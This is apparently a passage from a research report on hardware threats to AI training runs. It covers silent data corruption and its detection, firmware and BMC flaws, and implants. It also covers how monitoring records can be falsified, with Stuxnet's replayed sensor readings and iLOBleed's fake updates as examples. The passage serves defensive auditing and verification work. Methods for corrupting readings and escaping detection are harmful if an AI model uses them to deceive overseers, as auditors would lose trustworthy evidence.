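There is very little public evidence of real cases. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had yet found a real hardware trojan and that all examples came from universities. Their extended 2014 version again said that no cases had been reported in practice. In the later experiments described here, the researchers also made the alterations themselves. A disputed report about Supermicro servers concerned extra components on circuit boards, not changes inside a chip. This record would be more reassuring if more people checked, but a buyer would have to destroy expensive chips and obtain design files that manufacturers do not share.

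## Accidental computing errors in large training runs

Chips also make arithmetic errors when nobody has tampered with them. Any large group of machines includes a few with faulty circuits, and some of these pass their tests and report no errors but still return wrong results. These accidental errors test whether the operators of a training run would notice wrong arithmetic.

### How a chip returns a wrong result without reporting it

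Error-correcting codes protect data in memory, but many arithmetic circuits have no equivalent protection. A slightly defective or worn transistor may switch too late, causing the circuit to pass on a wrong bit undetected. This may happen only with certain numbers or at certain temperatures and voltages, so a chip can pass a test and still produce errors in use.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook, now Meta, in which files were disappearing from a database. Engineers traced the loss to one core, or computing unit, of one processor. The core correctly calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 52 as 142, but for 1.1 to the power of 53 it always returned 0 instead of 156, and the machine's logs showed no errors. The software used the result as a file's size, so it treated the file as empty and didn't write it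 out.

Dixit and colleagues tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors. In the same year, Google's engineers reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines in *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021). Both studies concerned ordinary processors. Meta (2025) has since estimated about one silent fault per thousand devices, which it attributes to the denser circuits in accelerators. At that rate, a training run on 16,000 accelerators would include about 16 faulty ones.

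### How one error reaches every copy of the model

In large training runs, many groups of accelerators each hold a copy of the model and process different data. Each group computes a gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which to change every weight. The groups then average their gradients and all apply the same update:

average gradient = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) ÷ N

If one of *N* groups has a gradient that is wrong by an amount *e*, the average is wrong by *e* ÷ *N*. With 1,000 groups, an error as large as the gradient changes the average by a thousandth. But a single flipped exponent bit can multiply one value by 65,536, and the value may still be more than 60 times too large after averaging.

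Some errors produce "not a number" (NaN), the code for an undefined result. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one accelerator can halt a whole cluster, Meta warns. Developers usually scale down any gradient above a set size, which limits the damage from large errors. However, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that an infinite gradient makes this safeguard reduce every value to zero. In a large run, every machine's work in that step would be lost.

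Averaging also hides where an error came from. Every copy of the model receives the same wrong update, so comparing their weights afterwards shows no difference.

### Faults during real training runs

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed six of the unexpected ones (1.4%) to silent data corruption, or about one every nine days. Altenbernd and colleagues cite a similar rate for Google's Gemini models, one disruption every week or two. These figures are minimums because they include only errors that somebody noticed.

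The most detailed report from an operator is ByteDance's *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied 23 GPUs with confirmed faults. Ten had failed offline tests that used real training workloads, and the other 13 had disrupted training. In ByteDance's records, only a quarter of such faults were found before the GPU entered service, and 40% appeared around a year later. The team attributes this to wear.

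In one incident, engineers restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint. The training loss, which measures the model's error on its training data, jumped in the first two runs but not in the next two. It jumped again in the fifth and sixth, at different steps. A software bug would usually cause a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and eventually confirmed that a GPU was faulty. Zheng and colleagues say engineers usually blame software first and may spend weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

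The telemetry (temperatures, clock speeds, memory error counts and status registers) looked the same on faulty and healthy GPUs. Kambli's *How-To Detect Silent Data Corruption in Distributed Training Jobs*, a guide for customers of the cloud company Crusoe, likewise warns that a clean result from NVIDIA's standard diagnostics does not rule out a fault.

Operators deal well with failures they can see. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on effective training. But that 97% would include any time spent computing wrong results if nobody noticed the error.

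### Faulty and healthy machines side by side

Operators rarely know what a training run would have produced without a fault. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) could make this comparison in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* because a cloud company lent them 15 machines that had failed its tests. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, with the same data and a fixed order of operations. Healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from a fault.

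The faulty machines varied widely in how often they made errors. In one experiment, three made none, while the worst got 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation wrong. Errors often came in bursts. They had a small effect on the gradient, with an error of at most 5.1% of its size.

The team then let the errors accumulate over 2,500 steps of training a model with about eight billion weights. On all 15 faulty machines, the training loss stayed nearly the same as on healthy machines, but the weights drifted steadily away from theirs. Most drifted at similar rates, even though some machines made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues infer that an error only starts the drift, which training then amplifies. An engineer watching the loss would not have noticed the faults, and comparing the weights would not have shown how serious each one was.

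Computing errors can change a model's weights without making the model worse. When the team fine-tuned an existing model to answer questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as those from healthy machines. Their answers differed no more than they would after reshuffling the training data. But on one faulty machine the loss jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model scored zero on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%.

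Each of these models trained on a single machine, so no healthy copies on other machines diluted the errors. A large run might suffer less from one faulty machine, but it would also contain more faulty machines and last much longer. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, another study of real faulty hardware, found that the damage depends strongly on the stability of training, and that NaNs appeared with larger models. NVIDIA's *Silent Errors in Large-Scale LLM Training* describes the effect on large runs as poorly understood.

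### What the checks catch and what they cost

The simplest check is a test workload, a calculation whose correct answer the operator knows. Meta runs one set of tests during maintenance, and these cover all its machines every 45 to 60 days. Another set runs alongside normal work for milliseconds or seconds at a time and covers all the machines within days. Both sets can miss a fault that appears only with particular data. When ByteDance repeated the work that had first raised an alarm, some faulty GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others only about once in 100 million attempts.

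After an alarm, ByteDance's system replays the suspect steps on two groups of machines and compares short digests of their results. Zheng and colleagues measured how many faulty GPUs each method found, and how many faults it found when they deliberately altered values.

| Check | Confirmed faulty GPUs found | Artificial faults found | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hardware diagnostics | 30% | Not tested | Not measured |
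| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% | Not tested | Not measured |
| Alarm on the loss or gradient size | 25% | 16–17% | None |
| Alarm on the optimizer's running averages | 50% | 33% | 1% |
| Replay and comparison | 100% | 91% | 3.9% |
| Recording and comparing every result | 100% | 100% | Over 1,000% |

The 100% for replay is weak evidence that it catches every faulty GPU, because ByteDance relies on replay to confirm faults, and a GPU that replay missed would probably not be on the list. Replay also starts only after something else has raised an alarm. The 91% is a better guide to how well the comparison works, though it comes from artificial faults, which may not resemble real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the resulting bit-flip errors.

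Meta also uses Hardware Sentinel, which looks for patterns in software failures, and says it outperforms test workloads by 41%. The ByteDance team applied the method to GPUs and found only 17.5% of the faulty ones. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Meta describes the tool as finding faulty processor cores.

**Checksums** can test a matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, without repeating it. Suppose a chip multiplies matrices A and B to get C. Adding up each row of C should give the same totals as multiplying A by the row totals of B, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B again. Because computers round their results, the two sets of totals can differ slightly even when the chip has made no error, so the check has to allow a small difference.

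Ma and colleagues found that checksums raised frequent alarms on one of their faulty machines and few or none on the others. They suggest that some errors were small enough to pass as rounding and others happened outside matrix multiplication. The check also slowed the accelerators, which may have made errors rarer. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar effect on two GPUs, whose error rates fell when the team monitored them closely. In the 16-bit format that developers commonly use for training, the checksums raised false alarms on healthy machines.

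**Duplicate computation** works for any operation, but repeating everything roughly doubles the computing needed. Ma and colleagues suggest adding one spare copy of the model that repeats the work of a different group of GPUs at each step. In a run with 100 groups, this would add about 1% to the hardware. If the groups were picked at random, the spare would take 100 steps on average to reach a GPU that was always wrong, and would have a one in 100 chance of catching a one-time error.

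Comparing copies exactly requires every machine to add numbers in the same order, because a different order changes the rounding. ByteDance had to rewrite parts of its software to do this, but then measured a slowdown of less than 0.01%. Other large developers could probably manage this too.

**Alarms on gradient size** take little computation but miss small errors. Altenbernd and colleagues combined the gradient's size with the size of the resulting weight change to identify suspicious steps, which they then repeated. This added about 1% to the running time and undid nearly all the damage in tests that used faults chosen for their large effects.

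*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same alarm on two language models with roughly a billion weights or fewer. With ten values corrupted at a time, the alarm prevented only about 40% of the lasting increase in loss and slowed training by 11% to 12%. With 100,000 values corrupted at a time, training without protection broke down, but training with the alarm suffered less lasting damage than it had with ten, evidently because the larger errors set off the alarm more reliably. Simpler alarms, for NaNs or jumps in the loss, did almost nothing against the small errors. The paper's own method, which combines selective recomputation with other safeguards, removed nearly all the damage and added 1.7% to 6.8% to the running time, but nobody has shown that it works as well on a frontier model.

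### From accidents to sabotage

The accidents show that arithmetic errors can persist unnoticed even in a training run that engineers are watching closely. Normal telemetry and a smooth loss curve are therefore weak evidence that nobody has interfered with the hardware. Engineers also tend to suspect their own code before the hardware, which would help a saboteur.

Accidental errors do not show that a saboteur could use computing errors to control what a model learns, because accidental errors are not directed at any outcome and later correct steps tend to dilute them. In one experiment by Altenbernd and colleagues, a fault at every step raised the final loss from 4.30 to 7.38. A fault in one step out of 100 raised it only to 4.33, and a fault in one out of 1,000 had no measurable effect. Errors large enough to do serious harm often crash the program or make the loss jump, while many others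 go unnoticed because they have so little effect.

A saboteur needs an error that escapes notice and has the intended effect. The small errors in Xia and colleagues' tests come closest, since they did lasting damage that simple alarms missed. But the researchers introduced them artificially, and the measured effect was a somewhat worse model, not a behaviour that a saboteur had chosen.

Deliberate errors could be severe even if random ones are mild. Most random changes to a finished model also do little, yet researchers have planted a backdoor by changing one carefully chosen bit. Public fault studies don't show whether someone could do something similar during training, because the errors they examine are accidental.

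Duplicate computation protects against sabotage better than alarms do, because it can reveal a wrong result whatever the cause and however small the error. But it works only if the two machines don't make the same mistake. Zheng and colleagues assume that at least one copy is healthy, which is reasonable when GPUs wear out independently but much less safe if a supplier altered a whole batch of chips or an intruder controls every server. Running the second copy on a different maker's chips would help against a compromised supplier, but those chips would round slightly differently, so the comparison would have to tolerate small differences and would miss the smallest errors.

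## Firmware flaws and break-ins reported in servers in use

Duplicate computation fails if one intruder controls every server, and firmware is a good place to take control without the owner noticing. There are three grades of evidence on how often attackers do this. Researchers regularly find flaws that would let an attacker into a server's firmware. Less often, a government agency or security company reports that attackers have used such a flaw. Occasionally, investigators recover an implant, malicious code that an attacker has left in a victim's machine.

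### Flaws in management controllers

In 2019, Eclypsium rented a whole server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the firmware of its BMC and gave the server back. When the team rented the same machine again, the change was still there. IBM's clean-up had removed an extra BMC account the team had created, but it had not reinstalled the firmware. The team called the flaw Cloudborne. IBM rated it low severity and began reinstalling BMC firmware between customers. Many AI developers rent whole GPU servers, so they too depend on the cloud company to undo anything the previous customer did.

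NVIDIA's security researchers examined BMC firmware made by AMI, which supplies many server makers. NVIDIA reports that they found 18 flaws and wrote working exploits for nine. Its account uses the BMC of the DGX H100, one of its AI servers, as an example but does not name the machine tested. One flaw let an attacker run code on the BMC without logging in. From the BMC, the team got into the host's operating system without a password and confirmed that it could switch off Secure Boot. The firmware also lacked several standard protections against memory errors, which made the exploits easier to write. AMI has since patched the flaws. Moore dates the work to 2023 in *Lights Out*, a 2026 conference talk.

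Secure Boot is supposed to stop the main processors from loading unapproved code, but in this case a separate, less protected computer could turn it off. Measured boot should record the change, which helps only if someone compares the measurements with the expected values.

Hopper servers with eight GPUs have another controller on the GPU board, the HGX Management Controller. In March 2025, NVIDIA published a high-severity bulletin on two flaws in these systems. The more serious one could let a BMC administrator gain administrator access to the GPU board's controller, and the attacker might then run code or tamper with data. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) rates its severity 8.1 out of 10, and NVD's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classes the cause as unsafe debugging access to an internal component. The other flaw, in the GPU's start-up firmware,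 could make the GPU stop working. NVIDIA fixed both in version 1.6.0 of the HGX software. heise online's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* noted that nobody had reported attacks at the time.

*CVE-2025-23337* describes a similar flaw in the same kind of controller on the newer GB200, GB300 and B300. The attacker must again already have administrator rights on the BMC. In its *Security Bulletin* (2025) for September, NVIDIA told owners of DGX and HGX systems to install updates for both controllers.

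These flaws are closer to the accelerators than any others described here. However, their published descriptions do not show that an attacker could change a GPU's firmware, and the GPU itself checks the signature on that firmware. Requiring administrator rights on the BMC is a useful barrier only if the BMC is secure. Eclypsium (2024) cites a flaw in the DGX A100's BMC that an attacker could exploit without logging in. NVIDIA patched it in January 2024.

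Supermicro's BMCs check the maker's signature before they install new firmware. In 2025, the firmware security company Binarly reported two ways to get a malicious image past that check. An attacker would first need administrator access to the BMC, but the malicious firmware would then remain even if the owner reinstalled the operating system. According to Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, Binarly found the flaws after Supermicro had patched an earlier one. Alex Matrosov, Binarly's head, told the outlet that the flaws offered "unprecedented persistence power" in Supermicro fleets, including those in AI data centres. Binarly sells tools for finding such flaws, but these are real, and Supermicro responded with new firmware.

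The amount of code in this equipment helps explain why researchers keep finding flaws. Matrosov and Pagani (2026) converted firmware back into readable code and counted about 8.9 million lines for one BMC, including its operating system. They counted 6.5 million lines the same way for the main part of a standard Linux system.

### How many controllers attackers can reach

An attacker can exploit a remote flaw in a BMC only if they can reach it over a network. Owners are supposed to keep BMCs on a separate, closed network, but many do not. In August 2026, HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, presented two large scans. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) reports that the first found more than 86,000 BMCs with management services open to the internet, 54% of them with at least one critical flaw. The second covered 126,761 BMCs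 inside company networks and found that nearly 29% had a critical flaw.

Moore's slides also give a narrower measure, the share of BMCs that an attacker could exploit easily, for example through a default password or a login bypass. It was 21% on the internet and 30% inside companies. The 30% figure is more relevant to an AI laboratory, which is unlikely to put its BMCs on the internet but could have an intruder on its internal network.

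runZero lists BMCs from HPE, Dell, Supermicro, AMI, Fujitsu and others as affected by newly found flaws, along with OpenBMC, an open-source version that several manufacturers adapt. TechSpot names NVIDIA among those manufacturers, and Moore's results include the BlueField-3, a network device that NVIDIA uses in its AI servers. runZero held back the details until makers could respond, and advised owners to limit access to trusted addresses in the meantime. On 15 September, a runZero researcher, todb (2026), in *Lights Out*, disclosed the OpenBMC flaws, which let an attacker bypass the login and gain greater privileges.

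A separate scan in May 2026 by researchers at Lava found far fewer exposed controllers. BTW Media reports that 36,872 internet addresses answered requests in IPMI, a common protocol for managing servers. Of these, 24,650 gave out data derived from a password before login, which lets an attacker test guesses offline. This weakness has been public since 2013. Moore counted as many as 75,000 BMCs with it, about three times Lava's figure. Different dates and scanning methods may explain some of the gap, but neither number is a reliable census.

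Lava's scan found AI equipment. The researchers worked out the factory passwords of two Supermicro systems at an unnamed company that provides GPUs, but did not log in. The company later fixed the problem. The results show that the machines were open to attack but provide no evidence that anyone had broken into them.

### The boot-firmware flaw of October 2026

Most hardware makers base their boot firmware on EDK II, an open-source project. On 22 October 2026, its maintainers disclosed a flaw in the part that lets a machine load its operating system over a network, and rated it 9.5 out of 10 for severity. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) explains that an attacker needs no password but has to reach the machine during the short time when it is booting over the network. The attacker can then always crash the machine, but must know its firmware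 version to run code on it. Google's researchers ran code this way in a laboratory, and the machine then started an unsigned operating system while Secure Boot was still on.

This is harder to detect than switching Secure Boot off, because the setting does not change. Code that runs this early could also falsify the measurements of whatever loads next, so measured boot offers less protection too. Companies often start servers over a network when they set up many at once, as the builders of an AI cluster must. Servers that start from their own disks are not exposed to this attack.

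Google found the flaw in May with a review system built on its Gemini models, and an internal Anthropic model found it separately in early September by reading the code. The faulty calculation dated from 2008, and the package containing it had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. Moore's team also relied heavily on AI models. It confirmed 123 findings and drafted 35 advisories for eight manufacturers in about a month. Attackers can use similar models, so old firmware is becoming less safe even when nobody changes it.

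The maintainers merged a fix on 15 October, but each manufacturer then has to add it to its own firmware, and each owner has to install the update. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) lists HPE updates from November, while Supermicro offered fixes for many older boards only on request. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines, and ThreatRoundup cites the company's estimate that critical fixes of this type take six to 12 months or more. By early December nobody had reported an attack, though exploit code was reportedly public.

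| Flaw | Affected equipment | What an attacker needs first | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudborne (2019) | IBM cloud servers rented whole | A rental contract | IBM reinstalls BMC firmware between customers |
| AMI flaws found by NVIDIA (2023) | BMCs in many makers' servers | Network access to the BMC, plus a login for some flaws | AMI patches |
| DGX A100 flaw (patched 2024) | NVIDIA DGX A100 | Network access to the BMC | NVIDIA update |
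| HGX controller flaw (2025) | Eight-GPU Hopper boards | Administrator rights on the BMC | HGX version 1.6.0 |
| Signature-check bypasses (2025) | Supermicro BMCs | Administrator rights on the BMC | New Supermicro firmware |
| OpenBMC flaws (2026) | BMCs based on OpenBMC | Network access to the BMC | Makers' updates; restricted access until then |
| EDK II flaw (2026) | Servers that start over a network | Network access during start-up | Makers' updates, model by model |

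### Flaws that attackers have used

The clearest case of exploitation concerns MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software. Eclypsium found that an attacker could bypass its login remotely, and AMI published the flaw on 11 March 2025 with the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* lists earlier MegaRAC disclosures in 2022 and 2023. AMI fixed the two affected version ranges in 12.7 and 13.5.

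On 25 June 2025, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It gave US federal agencies until 16 July to apply the fix or another mitigation, or to stop using the product. *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* names NVIDIA, Supermicro, AMD and Gigabyte among the companies that use the affected software, and reports that only some had released patches.

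The listing is good evidence that someone used the flaw, but GCVE's *CVE-2024-54085* (2025), a public record of the flaw, names no attacker or victim, does not give the number of machines affected, and marks use in ransomware as unknown. Eclypsium named five state-linked groups with a history of exploiting firmware or keeping access to valuable targets. They are reasonable suspects, but that history does not show that any of them used this flaw.

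Criminals have also broken in without exploiting a flaw. In 2018, a ransomware group called JungleSec took over Linux servers through management interfaces that still had their default passwords. New flaws also keep appearing. In 2026, Cisco disclosed one that let anyone who could reach the management controller on some of its servers become the controller's administrator without logging in. runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* gives its severity as 9.8. Cisco knew of no attacks using the flaw when it published the warning.

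### Implants recovered from victims

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported in February 2015 that a group it called the Equation Group could rewrite the firmware of hard disks from about a dozen makers. The implant survived reformatting the disk and reinstalling the operating system. Kaspersky had counted more than 500 victims of the group's tools worldwide but had found the disk implant on very few of their machines.

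In September 2018, the Slovak company ESET described LoJax, the first implant in modern boot firmware found in a real attack. ESET linked it to Sednit, a group that Western governments associate with Russian military intelligence, and to attacks on government bodies in the Balkans and in central and eastern Europe. LoJax was stored in a chip on the motherboard, so replacing the hard disk did not remove it.

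MoonBounce, firmware malware that Kaspersky described in January 2022, was stored in a flash chip on the motherboard, so it survived replacement of the disk. Kaspersky found it on a single machine and attributed it to APT41, a Chinese-speaking group.

Criminals had advertised BlackLotus on hacking forums for about $5,000 since at least October 2022. In March 2023, ESET confirmed that it could bypass Secure Boot on a fully updated Windows 11 machine. It could still exploit a flaw that Microsoft had fixed more than a year earlier because computers still accepted the old signed files containing the flaw. BlackLotus survived restarts and could turn off security software, but it was stored on the disk, so wiping the disk properly would remove it.

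The reports describe what each implant could survive, but it is unknown how long most of them stayed in any one machine. None of the four was in a BMC or an accelerator. The best-known BMC implant is iLOBleed, which the Iranian company Amnpardaz found in HPE servers in 2021. The cases show that states and criminals are willing to do the work needed to hide beneath the operating system, and BlackLotus made this ability available to anyone with a few thousand dollars.

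### The dispute over Supermicro's circuit boards

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for tiny chips to be added to Supermicro server boards at factories in China. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that 17 people had confirmed the tampering. All but a few of its sources were anonymous.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. Supermicro hired outside investigators to test a sample of its boards and announced in December 2018 that they had found no malicious hardware.

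In February 2021, Bloomberg published another, longer report on the subject, based on interviews with more than 50 people. It described a series of incidents since 2010 and a long US investigation that officials had kept secret to study the attackers. A few former officials and executives spoke on the record about warnings they had given or received. Supermicro called the article a collection of "disparate and inaccurate allegations" and said no government agency had ever told it of such an investigation.

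The number of sources suggests that US officials had concerns about Supermicro equipment. But the specific claim about added chips is weak, because nobody has publicly produced an altered board, and someone probably would have by now if almost 30 companies had received them. The outside test does not clear Supermicro either, because a sample can easily miss a small number of altered boards.

### China's questions about the H20

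On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain what it called backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator NVIDIA designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature.

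NVIDIA denied that its chips have any backdoor that would let someone control them remotely. In August, its chief security officer, David Reber, added that the chips have no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers and hostile states would try to exploit them.

The regulator's argument is weak, because lawmakers' request for a tracking feature suggests that the chips do not already have one, or at least that the lawmakers don't know of one. China had a commercial reason to raise doubts, since it wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, and NVIDIA had one to dismiss them. But outsiders cannot confirm NVIDIA's denial because the company keeps its firmware closed, which leaves Chinese buyers in the same position as an American laboratory that buys equipment from a supplier it does not fully trust.

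### Counterfeit and diverted hardware

In *AI's hidden attack surface*, Osborne (2026) warns of counterfeit chips "slipping into global distribution channels". The best-documented counterfeits are in network equipment. In 2020, the Finnish company F-Secure took apart two fake Cisco switches and found changes that defeated Cisco's checks for genuine hardware, but no backdoor. In May 2024, a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco equipment, some of which had ended up in military systems.

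Both cases look like fraud for profit, not espionage. They are still worrying because a hostile state could sell tampered hardware through the same dealers. A fake H100 would be easier to expose than a fake switch, since it would lack a key certified by NVIDIA and so fail attestation. The risk is greater for the many server parts whose origin cannot be checked this way.

Diversion means sending genuine chips to a buyer who is not supposed to have them. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA H100 and H200 GPUs, replacing the labels on some of them. Reuters had reported that August that US authorities were secretly putting location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, sometimes inside the servers, to catch smugglers. Nothing suggests that the trackers affected the computing, but the report is evidence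 that a government can open AI servers on their way to a buyer and add a device.

### AI laboratories and the lack of reported cases

None of the exploited flaws and implants described here involved an accelerator, and none of the named victims was an AI laboratory. There appears to be no public case of an attacker using a compromised accelerator against an AI laboratory.

As with hardware tampering in general, this is weak evidence that it has never happened, because few people look. An essay on BMCs, quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Eavesdropping System in Your Computer* (2013), calls activity on these controllers "essentially invisible" without a skilled hardware hacker or full control of the BMC's own operating system. Eclypsium warned in 2026 that attackers increasingly choose equipment about which defenders collect little data. Kaspersky noticed MoonBounce because its boot firmware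 scanner was running on customers' machines. Few owners run anything comparable on BMCs, and the closed firmware in accelerators is even harder for outsiders to examine.

A lack of reported compromises can be weak evidence that none have happened. Suppose attackers had compromised accelerators on 50 occasions, and each had a 1% chance of being discovered and made public. There would be about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that the public had heard of none of them. If the chance of discovery were 10%, that figure would fall to about 0.5%. Nobody knows the true discovery rate, but few people are looking, which suggests that it is low.

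Even so, such attacks may be rare, because tens of thousands of BMCs have known flaws and are much easier to break into than the firmware of an NVIDIA GPU.

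## How monitoring records can be false, and what tamper-evident logs guarantee

Someone who controls a server's BMC also controls the readings it supplies, and an administrator controls most of the others. Suppose an auditor asks for the records of a job that supposedly ran on 1,000 accelerators for six hours. Four failures could mislead the auditor:

- A record is missing because nobody made it. The monitoring program may have crashed, or someone may have run the job without starting it.
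- A record was false when the machine made it, because a sensor, a chip or its firmware supplied a wrong value.
- Someone altered or deleted a true record later.
- The operator has a true record but withholds it from the auditor.

Tamper-evident logs defend against later alteration. In the two best-documented cases below, Stuxnet and iLOBleed, the attackers did not need to alter stored records because they corrupted the readings at the source.

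### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware designed to damage the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) distinguishes two attacks that popular accounts usually treat as one. The earlier attack took over the Siemens controllers that managed the plant's valves and pressure sensors. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then closed valves so that gas built up in the centrifuges. Meanwhile, it replayed the recording in a loop to the operators' screens and the alarm software. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, the code also blocked operators from changing the valves during an attack, and the attackers planned for the pressure to reach five times the normal level. It is unclear whether the pressure ever got that high.

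As a second line of defence, the plant had small pressure controllers that should have opened exhaust valves. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the malware changed their calibration so that they treated any pressure as normal. The pressure controllers were separate devices, but they depended on the infected controller for their settings.

In 2009 the attackers switched to attacking the speed of the rotors. About once a month, the new version either raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, or slowed the rotors and brought them back up over 50 minutes. This version suspended the plant's own control program instead of replaying old readings. That program normally copied the latest speeds into the controller's memory, so monitoring software that read this memory would have found the speeds from just before the attack. Rotor speed is supposed to be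 constant, so an unchanging number would have looked normal to an operator.

The public discovery came from a Belarusian antivirus company, VirusBlokAda, rather than from the plant's readings. The company came across the later version in 2010, after the attackers had added Windows exploits and stolen certificates that made it conspicuous. Someone had uploaded the earlier version to a virus-scanning website in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. Langner believes staff could have heard the rotors slowing down if they had taken off their ear protection.

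Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) kept their own record of how many groups of centrifuges were installed and running at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used that record to show that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They call Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation, because parts of its attack sequences were still unknown, and so was how the plant's control system might have responded to them. Iran had also never let the inspectors see the control equipment closely enough to identify it. The inspectors' count was good evidence that something had gone wrong, but because Iran withheld that information, the count could not establish the cause.

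### iLOBleed

HPE calls the BMC in its servers iLO. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* reports that Amnpardaz had investigated incidents since 2020 in which an attacker hid malware in iLO's firmware. The malware blocked firmware updates and displayed a fake update process. Amnpardaz says in SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* that the fake update produced "all the right messages and logs" and showed the correct new version number where an administrator would look.

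The attackers exposed their deception by failing to copy HPE's redesign of the controller's web page. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* describes infected controllers that reported version 2.55 but still showed the page from version 2.30. Amnpardaz warned that attackers could correct this mistake. The attackers had also set the malware to wipe the servers' disks repeatedly, which Amnpardaz considered a blunder because it made discovery more likely.

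HPE responded that it had patched the underlying flaw in 2017 and told customers to install the update. That advice was sound only for clean servers, because on an infected server the infected firmware handled the update. Someone who said they worked for Amnpardaz made this point on HPE's user forum, in *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022). They added that an attacker could reinstall an old, vulnerable version on most servers, and that nobody yet had a trusted way to check the firmware directly. Amnpardaz published a free scanner later that month.

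Better storage would not have helped here, because the owner would have copied the false version numbers into even a perfectly secure archive.

### Readings that stop arriving

NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter reads temperature, power, memory use and errors from a server's GPUs and publishes them over the network for other monitoring software to collect. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the security company Lava had found more than 2,000 servers where anyone on the internet could see these readings without a password. Between March and May, the servers exposed readings from over 12,000 different GPUs, including H100s, H200s and B300s. About a quarter of the servers also exposed debugging pages, and an outsider could crash the exporter by sending those pages enough requests at once to use up its memory.

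Lava first assumed that careless operators had left the debugging pages on, but then reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's unmodified official software. NVIDIA had published a fix on 28 July. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) recorded no known attacks using the flaw on that day.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), an entry in a Croatian vulnerability database, rates the flaw's effect on availability as high and on integrity as none. An attacker could therefore stop the readings but not change them. An auditor can deal with a gap more easily than a false number, provided someone is looking for gaps. But an operator who had switched off monitoring on purpose could blame the gap on a crash.

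Monitoring tools can create other risks. AMD disclosed a flaw in its GPU metrics exporter that could let an outsider change a GPU's configuration, but only if the owner had installed a particular package.

NVIDIA also fixed flaws in two management programs in 2026. The worst flaw in Unified Fabric Manager, which runs InfiniBand networks, could let a logged-in user run code (Do Son, *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark*, 2026). NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller, which automates the setup of whole servers, had a password or key built into its code (Security NEXT, *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性*, 2026). Neither report describes any effect on monitoring records. The flaws matter to an auditor only if the evidence includes network or inventory records from these programs.

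Attackers also target stored logs. CISA analysed malware from Ivanti network devices that included a file for tampering with the device's logs, and commands for manipulating its integrity checks. Cryptographers have worked on protecting stored logs for decades, and their solutions are much stronger than any available defence against false readings.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns any amount of data into a digest of fixed length, also called a hash, like those used in measured boot. With a modern function such as SHA-256, a computer can calculate the hash of a record almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same hash. A hash chain uses this property to tie each record to all the earlier ones:

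h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is record number i, H is the hash function and h(i) is the hash stored beside the record. The chain starts from an agreed value, h(0). A log of one job might look like this:

| Record | Contents | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| r(1) | 09:00, job 17 started | h(1) = H(h(0), r(1)) |
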